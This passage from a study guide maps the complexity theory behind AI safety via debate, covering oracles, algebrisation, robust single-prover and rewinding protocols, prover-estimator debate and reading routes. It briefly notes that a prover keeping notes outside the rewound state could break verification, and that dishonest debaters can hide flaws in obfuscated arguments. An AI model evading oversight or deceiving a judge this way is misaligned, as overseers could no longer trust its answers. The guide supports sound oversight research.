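But a one-in-a-million chance of catching a lie is useless in practice, and the chance shrinks exponentially as the memory grows. Bob can see which half is false, so the verifier doesn't need luck to catch the lie. Polynomials also remove the need for luck, but only when the verifier can evaluate them.

#### Giving the verifier the polynomial

*Algebrisation* describes what remains true of the algebraic theorems when the computation uses an oracle A. Aaronson and Wigderson say that an inclusion "C is contained in D" algebrises if C with access to A is always contained in D with access to any low-degree extension of A. In the holiday example, the verifier may query the extension at (5, 7) and gets −23. IP = PSPACE algebrises because access to the extension solves the problem in the last step, and the multi-prover theorem MIP = NEXP algebrises too. Only the verifier's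 side gets the extension, and Aaronson and Wigderson do not know how to prove IP = PSPACE if the PSPACE program can use it as well.

An extension can be far more powerful than the oracle it comes from. Aaronson and Wigderson describe an observation by Juma and colleagues that a single query to the multilinear extension, with every variable set to 1/2, reveals how many questions have the answer yes. The extension of the traveller's answers is x + y − xy. Modulo 101, 1/2 is 51, and the extension's value at (51, 51) is 26. Multiplying by 4, the number of questions, gives 104, which is 3 modulo 101, so three of the answers are yes. A person who could answer at such points would reveal in one reply how many of all the possible questions they would answer yes to, so the extension is a poor model of a human judge.

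In *Affine Relativization*, Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017) propose a replacement for the definition of algebrisation. They object that combining two algebrising results might produce one that does not algebrise, and that algebrisation is undefined for most kinds of statement. *An axiomatic approach to algebrization* instead adds an axiom about checking NP problems with low-degree polynomials, and derives IP = PSPACE from it. Neither proposal affects the debate papers.

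#### Where to read about it

Textbooks usually treat relativisation as a lesson about *diagonalisation*, the technique of building a problem that differs from what every machine in a class computes. Arora and Barak cover it in their chapter on diagonalisation, long before Chapter 8 on interactive proofs. Sipser has a section on it in the chapter before interactive proofs. Goldreich, who co-wrote the random-oracle paper, defines oracle machines in his preliminaries. Thaler covers only the random oracles that model hash functions.

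A reader who goes straight to a book's chapter on interactive proofs can therefore miss the idea that determines how much of the chapter applies to debate. Lecture notes can be just as brief. Bun's *Lecture Notes 22* mentions Fortnow and Sipser's oracle in one line of its opening history. Section 1.3.1 of Aaronson and Wigderson's paper on algebrisation takes less than a page to explain which step fails and how to repair it.

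### Irving's heuristic

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, first author of "AI safety via debate", and Simon Marshall drew a rule of thumb from these results: a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Both Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues quote this rule. Overseers can question a person but cannot extend that person's judgement to a finite field.

Irving compares what a polynomial-time verifier needs with and without this requirement. The last row concerns RE, the class of problems whose yes answers a program can confirm if given enough time.

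| To reach | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two provers who cannot communicate | two competing provers whom the other parties can question like oracles |
| RE | two provers who share entangled qubits | two competing provers with pointers into a memory of unlimited size |

The second row on the right is cross-examination, which replaces the algebra of MIP = NEXP with the strong assumption that the two provers play a zero-sum game optimally, whereas the textbook theorem allows them to conspire. Irving calls the third row silly because no computer has unlimited memory.

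He has not precisely defined what counts as a non-relativising result, and he would welcome an application that broke the rule, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule covers only verifiers that resemble people. When a program can check the answer, as with self-proving models, other techniques are available. He also considers relativising necessary but not sufficient. A single oracle shared by everyone represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of what the machines can work out, so modelling both takes a second oracle.

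### One prover and a robust computation

Debate avoids algebra by assuming that one debater is truthful. Chen and colleagues object that it also requires two equally capable models and a training method that rewards honesty, and they ask whether one untrusted prover could be enough. One prover is not enough for some computations. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that the verifier has to check every answer from a random oracle if the output depends on all of them.

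Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, the result of a 600 to 400 vote among 1,000 people can withstand 99 wrong answers, because a majority of 501 remains. But a single wrong answer changes whether the number of yes answers is odd. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a wrong answer may also change which questions come next. The fraction ε is measured over the questions actually asked.

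Their simplest protocol for robust computations has three steps.

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree, which fixes the list.
2. He uses Kilian's argument to prove that the computation, run with the answers on that list, gives the output he claims.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and he reveals them. She puts those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

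The second step can use the textbook methods because it doesn't query the oracle. The oracle's answers are already on a list, so they are ordinary inputs to an ordinary circuit. In the third step, the verifier asks only real questions, such as whether the traveller would enjoy a cheap holiday without sun. The protocol therefore works with any oracle, as Irving's heuristic requires, even though part of it may rely on algebra.

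#### How many checks are enough

Suppose the computation is 1%-robust and the prover's output is wrong. If at most 1% of the listed answers were wrong, the output would still be right, so more than 1% must be wrong. Each random check misses them with probability below 0.99, and 110 checks all miss with probability below

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.331,

which is just under 1/3. With 459 checks the probability falls below 1%. These numbers are the same for a list of ten thousand answers as for one of ten billion.

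The published protocols use somewhat more checks. Chen and colleagues take 2/ε samples, which is 200 when ε is 1%, and there is about a 13% chance that all 200 miss. Guan and colleagues take (ln 6)/ε, or 180, to keep the total error below 1/3, since other parts of their protocol can also fail.

The saving disappears without robustness. If a single wrong answer among 10,000 could change the output, the verifier would have to check 6,667 of them to have a two-thirds chance of finding it.

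#### How often computations are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and an output means little if a few mistakes could reverse it. They also suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust.

Simple repetition does not achieve this for every task. Suppose a computation uses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd. Asking 101 people each question and taking the majority answer protects against scattered mistakes. But a cheating prover can still reverse the result by changing 51 answers to a single question, which is 0.05% of the 101,000 answers. Chen and colleagues leave formalising how redundancy produces robustness as an open problem.

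The paper's opening example is also a difficult case. The task is to verify that every passage of a long legal contract is correct. If exactly one passage in 10,000 is wrong, the correct verdict is no, but changing the answer about that one passage makes it yes. A spot check suits the weaker claim that at least 99% of the passages are correct. In a debate, Bob could point to the bad passage. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether a program contains a back door.

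#### Other versions of the protocol

The simplest protocol uses a hash tree, so it is only an argument. Chen and colleagues also give versions that use proofs of proximity instead and are sound against any prover. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum for each batch of the list, which prevents him from switching between nearly identical lists as the verifier's questions arrive.

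These versions take the verifier more time. For a circuit with ℓ oracle calls, depth D and no dependence between questions, her running time includes the terms εℓD and 1/ε. With a million calls, a depth of 100 and 1% robustness (ε = 0.01), the first term is a million. She can reduce it by treating the computation as less robust than it is. At 0.01%, the two terms add up to about 20,000 steps, but the number of questions to the oracle rises from roughly 100 to roughly 10,000. These figures leave out logarithmic factors and the time needed to read the input.

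A different protocol does not require robustness, but it does require the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes his questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random field point, and the prover reveals the values of both polynomials at that point. She queries the oracle on the first value and checks that the reply equals the second. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, this one query almost certainly exposes a lie.

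That question is usually about a field point for which a human judge has no answer, so this protocol fits algebrisation rather than Irving's heuristic. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database such as the web as the oracle, since any database has a low-degree extension. But someone the verifier trusts must then compute the extension, and its value at such a point generally depends on every entry in the database.

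### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues use the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. Their protocol restores the prover before each question instead of using a hash tree, so it needs no cryptography.

After reading the circuit once, the verifier takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. The honest prover takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, plus about 1/ε. Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, but not if it can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. An AI agent with access to the internet or a shared disk could break the protocol this way.

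Guan and colleagues tested the protocol using a digit classifier with the same design as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle takes six pixels of a handwritten digit and a proposed answer, and returns whether the classifier gives the same answer. Each circuit queries the oracle on many random sets of pixels from one image and takes a majority vote. The largest circuits contain 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls.

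Across the circuit sizes, the verifier's median number of oracle queries was between 74 and 80, typically about 76, with an error probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. It needed so few because the circuits were very robust, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. At 1% robustness, the same error bound would take about 2,800 queries.

Computing time improved less. Verification was slower than running the circuit directly until the circuit had about seven million oracle calls. At the largest size, it took about an eighth as long. The prover needed about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. Guan and colleagues note that this comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because their circuits look up the classifier's answers in a table. If each answer came from a person or a large model, saving queries would matter far more.

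The experiment does not show that the protocol is useful for oversight. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images whose circuits were at least 12.5% robust at the smallest size, and they acknowledge that the verifier could estimate a majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels. The protocol is needed when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and their circuits do neither.

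### Which assumption to accept

| Protocol | Assumption about the provers | Assumption about the task | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination | one debater is truthful and finds the flaw | none, if the oracle always gives the same answer | a constant number |
| Chen and colleagues, argument | limited computing power | robust computation | 2/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | limited computing power | oracle with values at field points | 1 |
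| Guan and colleagues | no memory outside the saved state | robust computation | about 1.8/ε for an error of 1/3 |

The two sides differ less than the title *How to Avoid Debate* suggests. The protocols for robust computations relativise, so they satisfy Irving's heuristic. Newer debate protocols also restrict the computation, for example through the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. In practice, the choice between them depends on whether a given task is more likely to be robust or to have a truthful debater who can find the flaw. Nobody has measured robustness on realistic oversight tasks, and Chen and colleagues list this among their open problems. Their model also gives the verifier a written description of the computation, which she will not have for tasks people do not know how to do.

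Algebra is still relevant to oversight, because the heuristic rules out theorems that need the oracle's value at field points but not algebra applied to a record of the oracle's answers. A reader who works only on debate needs the textbook section on oracles and enough sum-check to see why its last step fails when the oracle is human judgement. Anyone who wants to improve the single-prover protocols needs that section too, along with sum-check, multilinear extensions and interactive oracle proofs in full. The section on oracles matters for them because the protocols for robust computations work only because they don't apply algebra to the oracle itself.

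## Tools that the interactive-proof textbooks leave out

The textbook chapters on interactive proofs and oracles are enough to follow the messages in any of the newer debate protocols, but not the proofs that the protocols work. Those proofs treat one debater as a forecaster, measure how much a conclusion depends on each piece of evidence, and use theorems about learning from examples that an opponent chooses. Researchers introduced these tools to deal with the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

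### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. As in the earlier example with two large primes, both debaters know the conclusion is false but lack the computing power to find the faulty step. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to challenge a single step. He can only pick one at random, so Alice wins 999 times in 1,000. The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about an argument with 1,000 correct steps.

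A debater can pick a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat this with many other subclaims. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims are false, but they are hard to tell from the true ones. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied in debates between people.

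Writing out the whole argument for the judge would avoid the problem but is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on debate theory, explains that the version a human can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be either short or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. The newer protocols formalize this robustness.

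### What the estimator does

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates probabilities instead of looking for the flaw. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works as follows.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these combinations implies a new answer to the question. If Alice said "too low", she receives the new answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse.
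3. Alice picks a subclaim, and step 2 repeats until the subclaim is simple enough for a human. The human's ruling then replaces the random draw.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level. For example, suppose three studies all found that a drug works. Alice is asked whether most of them did, and she says yes. With ρ = 1.5, the rewards at the three stages have weights of 4/9, 2/3 and 1. The table gives Alice's average rewards when she plays honestly.

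| Bob's estimates | First reward | Consistency check | Human ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 40% for yes, then 100% for each study | 0.178 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.578 |
| 40% for yes, then 60% for each study | 0.178 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.578 |

In the last row, Bob gives a 60% chance that a random two of the three studies failed. This is consistent with his original 40%, but he is off by 40 percentage points on every study, and the human ruling reveals the error. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob does best by telling the truth.

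Bob can now answer the 1,000-step argument with vague doubt, without identifying the wrong step. He assigns the false conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a 99.9% probability of being right. If Alice picks a step at random and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the step is right and loses 0.999 the one time in 1,000 that it is wrong, so on average she gains nothing.

### Why arguments have to be stable

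The same vague doubt can also defeat an honest Alice. If the rewards stay the same but the question becomes whether *all* three studies found that the drug works, Bob can again say 40%, then give a 60% chance that one random study failed. He is now off by only 20 percentage points on each study, and Alice's total falls to 0.378, less than she would get if Bob were honest. With 1,000 studies, he could say 0% and reduce her total to 0.001.

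*Stability* rules out such arguments. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When the subclaims are all true, the smallest possible ρ is 1.5 for a step that takes the majority of three subclaims, 3 for a step that requires all three to be true, and 1,000 for a step that requires all of 1,000 to be true.

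Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if unstable ones also exist. If she has none, she may lose even if her answer is correct.

Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to spell out what the question means before presenting any evidence, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows. The institute asks whether something like error correction could make unstable arguments stable. The agenda uses the paper's notation for stability from before the 2026 correction.

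### Sensitivity and block sensitivity

Query complexity already had a name for this kind of stability, defined for a particular list of yes-or-no answers and a rule that combines them into one result.

- **Sensitivity** is the number of answers that would each flip the result if changed alone.
- **Block sensitivity** is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of answers such that changing every answer in any one group flips the result.
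- **Fractional block sensitivity** lets the groups overlap but gives each a weight. For every answer, the weights of the groups that contain it may add up to at most 1. The measure is the largest total weight possible.

The table shows the values of two rules on three answers, where 1 means yes. OR is yes if at least one answer is yes.

| Answers | OR: sensitivity | OR: block sensitivity | Majority: sensitivity | Majority: block sensitivity | Majority: fractional |
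|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

A rule's overall value is the largest in its column, so sensitivity and block sensitivity are both 3 for OR and 2 for majority. For OR, the fractional value equals the block sensitivity in every row.

For majority, the measures differ on the row 111. Changing one answer leaves a majority of two, so the sensitivity is 0. Changing any two answers flips the result, but any two pairs overlap, so the block sensitivity is 1. If each of the three pairs has weight 1/2, the weights on each answer add up to its limit of 1, and the total weight is 1.5.

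That is also the value of ρ in the example with three studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues uses this measure directly. Bob assigns each answer a weight so that every group of answers that could flip the result has a total weight of at least 1 and the overall total is as small as possible. By linear-programming duality, this overall total equals the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks one answer to challenge, with probability proportional to its weight. For a majority with answers 111, each weight is 1/2, so he picks each answer with probability 1/3. If the result is wrong, at least two of the three answers are wrong, so he challenges a wrong one with probability at least 2/3, which is 1 divided by the total weight of 1.5. For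 OR with answers 100, the single yes gets all the weight, so he always challenges it.

Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false to do this. He only needs to understand how the result depends on them.

The proof that no checker can do much better uses the same weights in reverse. However a checker spreads its questions, some group that flips the result receives at most a 1/ρ share of them, and changing the answers in that group will probably go unnoticed. Over d levels, the share falls to 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker that errs at most a third of the time needs at least 22 questions. Barnes and Christiano were therefore right to doubt that a debater could do better than a random search for recursive arguments of this form, as long as human judgement is a black box.

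Arora and Barak's chapter on decision trees introduces sensitivity and block sensitivity. For the fractional version, both debate papers cite *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2016) by Raghav Kulkarni and Avishay Tal. Arora and Barak's chapter also helps with a lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in "Debate is efficient with your time". A decision tree that reads at most ℓ bits on any path has fewer than 2^ℓ branching points, so if the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

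### Estimates that pass for the truth

In the 1,000-step example, the probabilities Bob should give are obvious. In general, he has to estimate probabilities for subclaims he cannot solve, and Alice may know things about them he has missed. The soundness proof shows that he can always give estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth.

Suppose half the subclaims in a set of debates are about chemistry, and 80% of those are true. The rest are true half the time, in no pattern that Alice can detect. If Bob says 50% for everything, Alice can catch his error by counting true chemistry claims, which make up 40% of all subclaims, while his estimates imply 25%. If he says 80% for chemistry and 50% for the rest, both figures are 40%. His estimate is still wrong for every subclaim, since each is either true or false, but Alice can't exploit his errors.

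The formal condition covers every test in a given class. A test takes the question, the answers and Bob's estimates, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Its average output on the true answers must differ by less than δ from its average output on answers drawn at random from Bob's estimates. The class contains tests that a small circuit can run with a few queries to Alice, so a more capable Alice requires a more capable Bob.

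This definition is a close variant of one that *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed for programs that predict events such as a patient's survival. If half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell the two groups apart, then predicting 50% for everyone is the best any efficient program can do.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four kinds of auditor. The first sees only patients and outcomes, the second also sees the predictions for those patients, the third may ask for predictions about other patients, and the fourth may read the program's code. Alice's tests resemble the second auditor's, so a debate researcher can read the introduction and Section 2.1 and skip the later sections on auditors with more access.

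*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), is an easier place to start. It begins with weather forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. If so, an observer who sees only the forecasts and the weather can't tell real weather from weather drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. But a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is also perfectly calibrated. The stricter condition of *multicalibration* requires calibration within many subgroups, such as days in September. It is equivalent to indistinguishability for an observer who also sees which subgroup each day belongs to. Sections 1.2 and 1.4 cover these ideas in a few pages.

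### Gradient descent and regret

The proof builds Bob's estimates by repeated correction. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever some test can distinguish his estimates from the truth by δ or more, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates, then adjusts them to be valid probabilities again. He stops when no test succeeds.

The proof shows that Bob stops soon by treating each correction as a step of *online gradient descent*. In online learning, a learner repeatedly makes a choice and then sees a loss function, which an opponent may have picked in response to that choice. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Ordinary gradient descent minimises one fixed function, but in this proof each new test is one that Bob's latest estimates fail. The regret bound for online gradient descent holds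 even when an opponent picks losses this way.

Bob's loss in each round is the difference that the test finds, which is at least δ. The true answers would have had a loss of zero on every test, so his average regret is at least δ. After T corrections with q subclaims, the guarantee puts his average regret at no more than

3√(2^q) / √T.

Both can hold only if T is at most 9 × 2^q/δ². With two subclaims and δ = 0.1, Bob needs at most 3,600 corrections, however many questions there are.

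Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a Bob of modest size exists, and training might not find him. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda says the exponential-time construction is probably necessary and lists a proof of this as an open problem.

Elad Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), which the debate paper cites, covers online gradient descent in Section 3.1. The loss in the debate proof is an absolute value, which has a corner at zero, so the proof uses *subgradients*, which replace the slope at such corners. Chapter 2 of *Online Learning* (2019), another free textbook, covers both the gradient and subgradient versions in about 16 pages. Section 4.4 of Hazan's lecture notes *Optimization for Machine Learning* is much shorter and bounds total regret by 3GD√T, where G limits the steepness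 of the losses, D is the width of the set of choices and T is the number of rounds. The debate paper divides this bound by T and uses a constant half as large.

### Who moves first

Bob's estimates have to pass the tests of one particular Alice, so the proof has to fix her strategy before constructing them. The paper therefore analyses a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. An honest Alice loses nothing by committing first, because her strategy works against every Bob. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

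In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob's odds depend only on the argument in front of him, so honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues say that training towards such an equilibrium is much more stable in practice.

Neither paper requires a full course in game theory. Section 3.2 of the prover-estimator paper defines a Stackelberg equilibrium in half a page. Chapter 8 ("Games, Duality and Regret") of Hazan's textbook is a suitable next step because it connects games to the regret bounds that the proof uses.

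Regret also matters when the debaters don't yet know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question and two possible arguments. If Alice uses the good argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the bad one, the judge repeats Bob's answer. Suppose Bob always agrees with Alice. She has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the bad argument, in which case the judge approves every time and she never changes her mind.

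By the usual measure, worst-case loss, this Bob is playing optimally. All his strategies do equally badly, because an Alice with the good argument could beat any Bob in every round. Regret leaves out the rounds he could not have won, and a Bob who minimises it always contradicts Alice. She then loses at most 1.5 rounds on average before settling on the right answer and the good argument. She also loses when she defends the right answer with the bad argument, so not every lost round is a wrong answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that the debaters' combined regret is always at least the number of wrong answers, although in other examples that regret stays high.

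The paper by Lechner and colleagues uses mistake bounds, a different part of online learning from the gradient methods in the prover-estimator proof. Its *debate learning dimension* plays the role of the Littlestone dimension, which is the best possible mistake bound for a learner that sees the correct labels. Lechner and colleagues cite *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009) by Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz for the standard theory.

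### Christiano's case for learning theory

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, held an online question session on 30 April and 1 May 2021, shortly after leaving OpenAI to do more theoretical work. Asked which part of theoretical computer science would be most useful for alignment, Christiano (2021), in *AMA*, answered that learning theory "definitely seems most relevant". He thought designing and analysing algorithms in any area was also useful practice, especially in cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory. But he thought it gave much less benefit for the effort than learning theory, particularly for people who only study an area without doing research in it.

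Christiano was talking about alignment as a whole, four years before prover-estimator debate. His answer is weaker advice for someone who wants to read the debate papers, since most of them use no learning theory. One chapter on online gradient descent and the opening of the calibration survey are enough for that reader. Learning theory matters much more to anyone who wants to know whether training will produce the honest debaters that the theorems describe. Lechner and colleagues think this question should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight, and the interactive-proof textbooks do not address it.

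## Choosing an order of study and checking progress

Alignment researchers have published several recommendations for studying theory, including Christiano's advice on learning theory. Most are for other kinds of research, so their chapter selections omit much of what a debate researcher needs.

### Existing reading lists

Of these lists, only the one in the UK AI Security Institute's agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, covers debate. The agenda is undated but cites work from 2025, and it names no textbook. The institute recommends starting with its safety case based on debate and the prover-estimator paper. It lists the 2018 paper and the work on cross-examination and doubly-efficient debate as previous research. For games between a prover and a verifier, it recommends reading Hammond and Adam-Day's paper first.

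The agenda is meant for people who already know complexity theory and want an open problem to work on, and this order suits them. It is nearly backwards for a newcomer, because the prover-estimator paper requires more background than any other debate paper.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) includes Goldreich's textbook, "especially chapters 1, 2, 5, 10". In the 2008 edition, these chapters cover preliminaries, P and NP, space complexity, and approximate or average-case solutions. Much of this helps with debate, since Chapter 1 defines oracle machines and Chapter 5 proves that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. But the selection omits Chapter 3 (the polynomial hierarchy) and Chapter 9 (interactive proofs). Kosoy made the list for her own research on alignment through learning theory. She warns that she has not read every entry from cover to cover and that some may not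 be the best sources.

Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016) recommends Chapters 1 to 5 and 7 of Sipser, and lists complexity theory among the subjects "more remotely related" to AI safety. These chapters cover automata, computability and time complexity. They end one chapter before the theorem that Irving and colleagues cite for debate, a proposal that appeared two years after the syllabus. A note from April 2024 directs readers to newer resources.

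The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once listed Sipser's book among its recommended courses. Its later guide, Soares's *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, instead recommends the first four chapters of *Computability and Logic* by George Boolos and colleagues. That book covers what computers can compute, however long they take, so it doesn't prepare readers for NP or PSPACE. Soares kept only the prerequisites for MIRI's research, which was mostly about logic and decision theory. MIRI has updated the guide only lightly since 2015.

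Some alignment researchers recommend breadth instead, arguing that the first exposure to a field brings most of the benefit. They would have students take one algorithms course, for NP-completeness and reductions, alongside subjects such as economics and biology. This may help someone looking for new ideas about intelligent agents, but someone who has to decide whether a debate theorem is correct needs to know one small area well.

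Two other guides cover complexity theory but not debate. *An Opinionated Guide to Computability and Complexity* (Noosphere89, 2023) began a series on the Alignment Forum about what different machines can compute and which problems people can solve in practice. Mullins's *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* is more useful because it gives an order of study: discrete mathematics, then Harry Porter's video lectures on Turing machines, then Arora and Barak with Part 3 of Sipser. For videos, Mullins suggests the second half of O'Donnell's undergraduate course and the first half of his graduate course. A student who follows the video advice literally will stop around lecture 13 of the graduate course and miss IP = PSPACE in lecture 17.

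Nobody appears to have published a study order for debate theory that matches papers to textbook chapters. The Iliad Intensive's one-day debate module comes closest.

### Papers first or textbooks first

Starting with the papers shows a reader what the theory is for. It also saves time, because each paper uses only a few sections of a textbook. A student who decides to finish Arora and Barak first could spend a year on it and never reach a debate paper. Soares tells readers of his guide to skip what they already know and asks them not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away".

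Textbooks are useful because papers compress their arguments. The proof of the 2018 theorem is two sentences long because it relies on Sipser's book for the rest. Papers also rarely have exercises, so a reader can misunderstand a definition without noticing. Leike recommends doing plenty of exercises to make sure you understand a topic "instead of just thinking you understand it".

Published proofs can also be wrong, as in the first version of the prover-estimator paper. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) lists five errors in the design or analysis of proof systems. One paper understated the probability of cheating, and an omission in another led to a vulnerability in several pieces of software. A newcomer who gets stuck on a paper can't easily tell whether the mistake is theirs or the paper's, but textbook exercises give them a way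 to find out.

For most people, the best plan is to alternate between papers and textbooks. They can read the introduction and theorem statements of one paper, list every term they can't define, study the textbook sections that define those terms, and then return to the paper. For the 2018 paper, the list might include NP, PSPACE, TQBF and the polynomial hierarchy, which Sipser covers in Chapters 7, 8 and 10. Someone who can regularly question a complexity theorist can rely more on papers, because the theorist will catch the misunderstandings that exercises would otherwise reveal.

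### Three routes

The hours in the tables below are rough estimates that were not checked against real students, and the actual time could easily be half or double. They include exercises and assume a reader who can program and has seen proofs and basic probability but has never studied complexity theory. Section numbers refer to Sipser's third edition and Thaler's free draft of July 2023.

#### Following a debate paper's claims

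This route is for people who want to know what a debate theorem guarantees and under which assumptions, but do not need to check its proof.

| Stage | Read | Practise | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First look | theory section of the 2018 debate paper | list the unfamiliar terms | 3 |
| 2. P and NP | Sipser 3.1, 3.2 and 7.1–7.4 | exercises with printed solutions | 14 |
| 3. Memory and games | Sipser 8.1–8.3, with MIT lectures 17–19 | the questions on memory in MIT's Problem Set 6 | 10 |
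| 4. Oracles and proofs | Sipser 9.2, 10.3 and the definitions in 10.4 | the quiz on visible coin tosses in MIT lecture 25 | 5 |
| 5. Papers | the 2018 paper again, then the introductions and theorems of the doubly-efficient and October 2026 papers | restate each theorem without symbols | 8 |

The total is 40 hours, or eight weeks at five hours a week. Someone who has taken a first complexity course can skip stages 2 and 3 and finish in about 16 hours.

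Each stage needs a test that a reader could fail. After stage 2, a reader could try writing a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when three colours are enough to colour four points, all linked to each other, so that no linked points share a colour. Twelve variables are enough, one for each pairing of a point with a colour. Four clauses require every point to have a colour, and 18 more stop linked points from sharing one. It is also correct to add 12 clauses that stop a point from having two colours. The formula has no satisfying assignment, because the four points need four colours.

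After stage 3, you can check your progress by writing down the midpoint formula from the proof that TQBF is PSPACE-complete and explaining why it contains only one copy of the smaller formula. If you remember the formula but not the reason for the "for all" quantifier, it's worth rereading Section 8.3.

The test for stage 4 is to add an oracle to the formula game and say when the judge uses it. The judge needs it only for the final check, after the players have set every variable.

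To check progress at stage 5, a reader can ask whether the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* saves the judge any work on a program that outputs yes only if 100 separate human judgements are all yes. It does not, because the program's sensitivity K is about 100 and the protocol needs on the order of K² judgements, or 10,000. A reader who answers yes has probably remembered that the protocol is efficient but not that this depends on K being small.

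#### Checking a debate paper's proofs

This route follows the first one and takes about 100 more hours. Its stages go from the easiest proofs to the hardest, so a reader who cares about only one paper can stop early.

| Stage | Background | Paper | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random answers | the start of Sipser 10.2, on reducing errors by repetition; bounds on sampling error | doubly-efficient debate, Theorem 6.2 | 20 |
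| 2. Sensitivity | Sipser 9.3; Arora and Barak's chapter on decision trees; linear-programming duality | the two 2026 papers on query complexity and sensitivity | 35 |
| 3. Online learning | Hazan's Section 3.1; Sections 1.2 and 1.4 of Gopalan and Hu's survey | prover-estimator debate, July 2026 version | 45 |

A good test for stage 1 is to read the protocol as a program. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) gives its core in about 20 lines of Lean. At each step, Alice gives a probability and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the program draws a random bit with that probability and moves on. If he rejects, the verifier, called Vera in the code, gives a verdict and the debate ends. Someone who understands the code should be able to explain why Vera's work does not grow directly with the number of steps: she acts at most once per debate. The length can still affect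 her work indirectly, because longer computations may be more sensitive.

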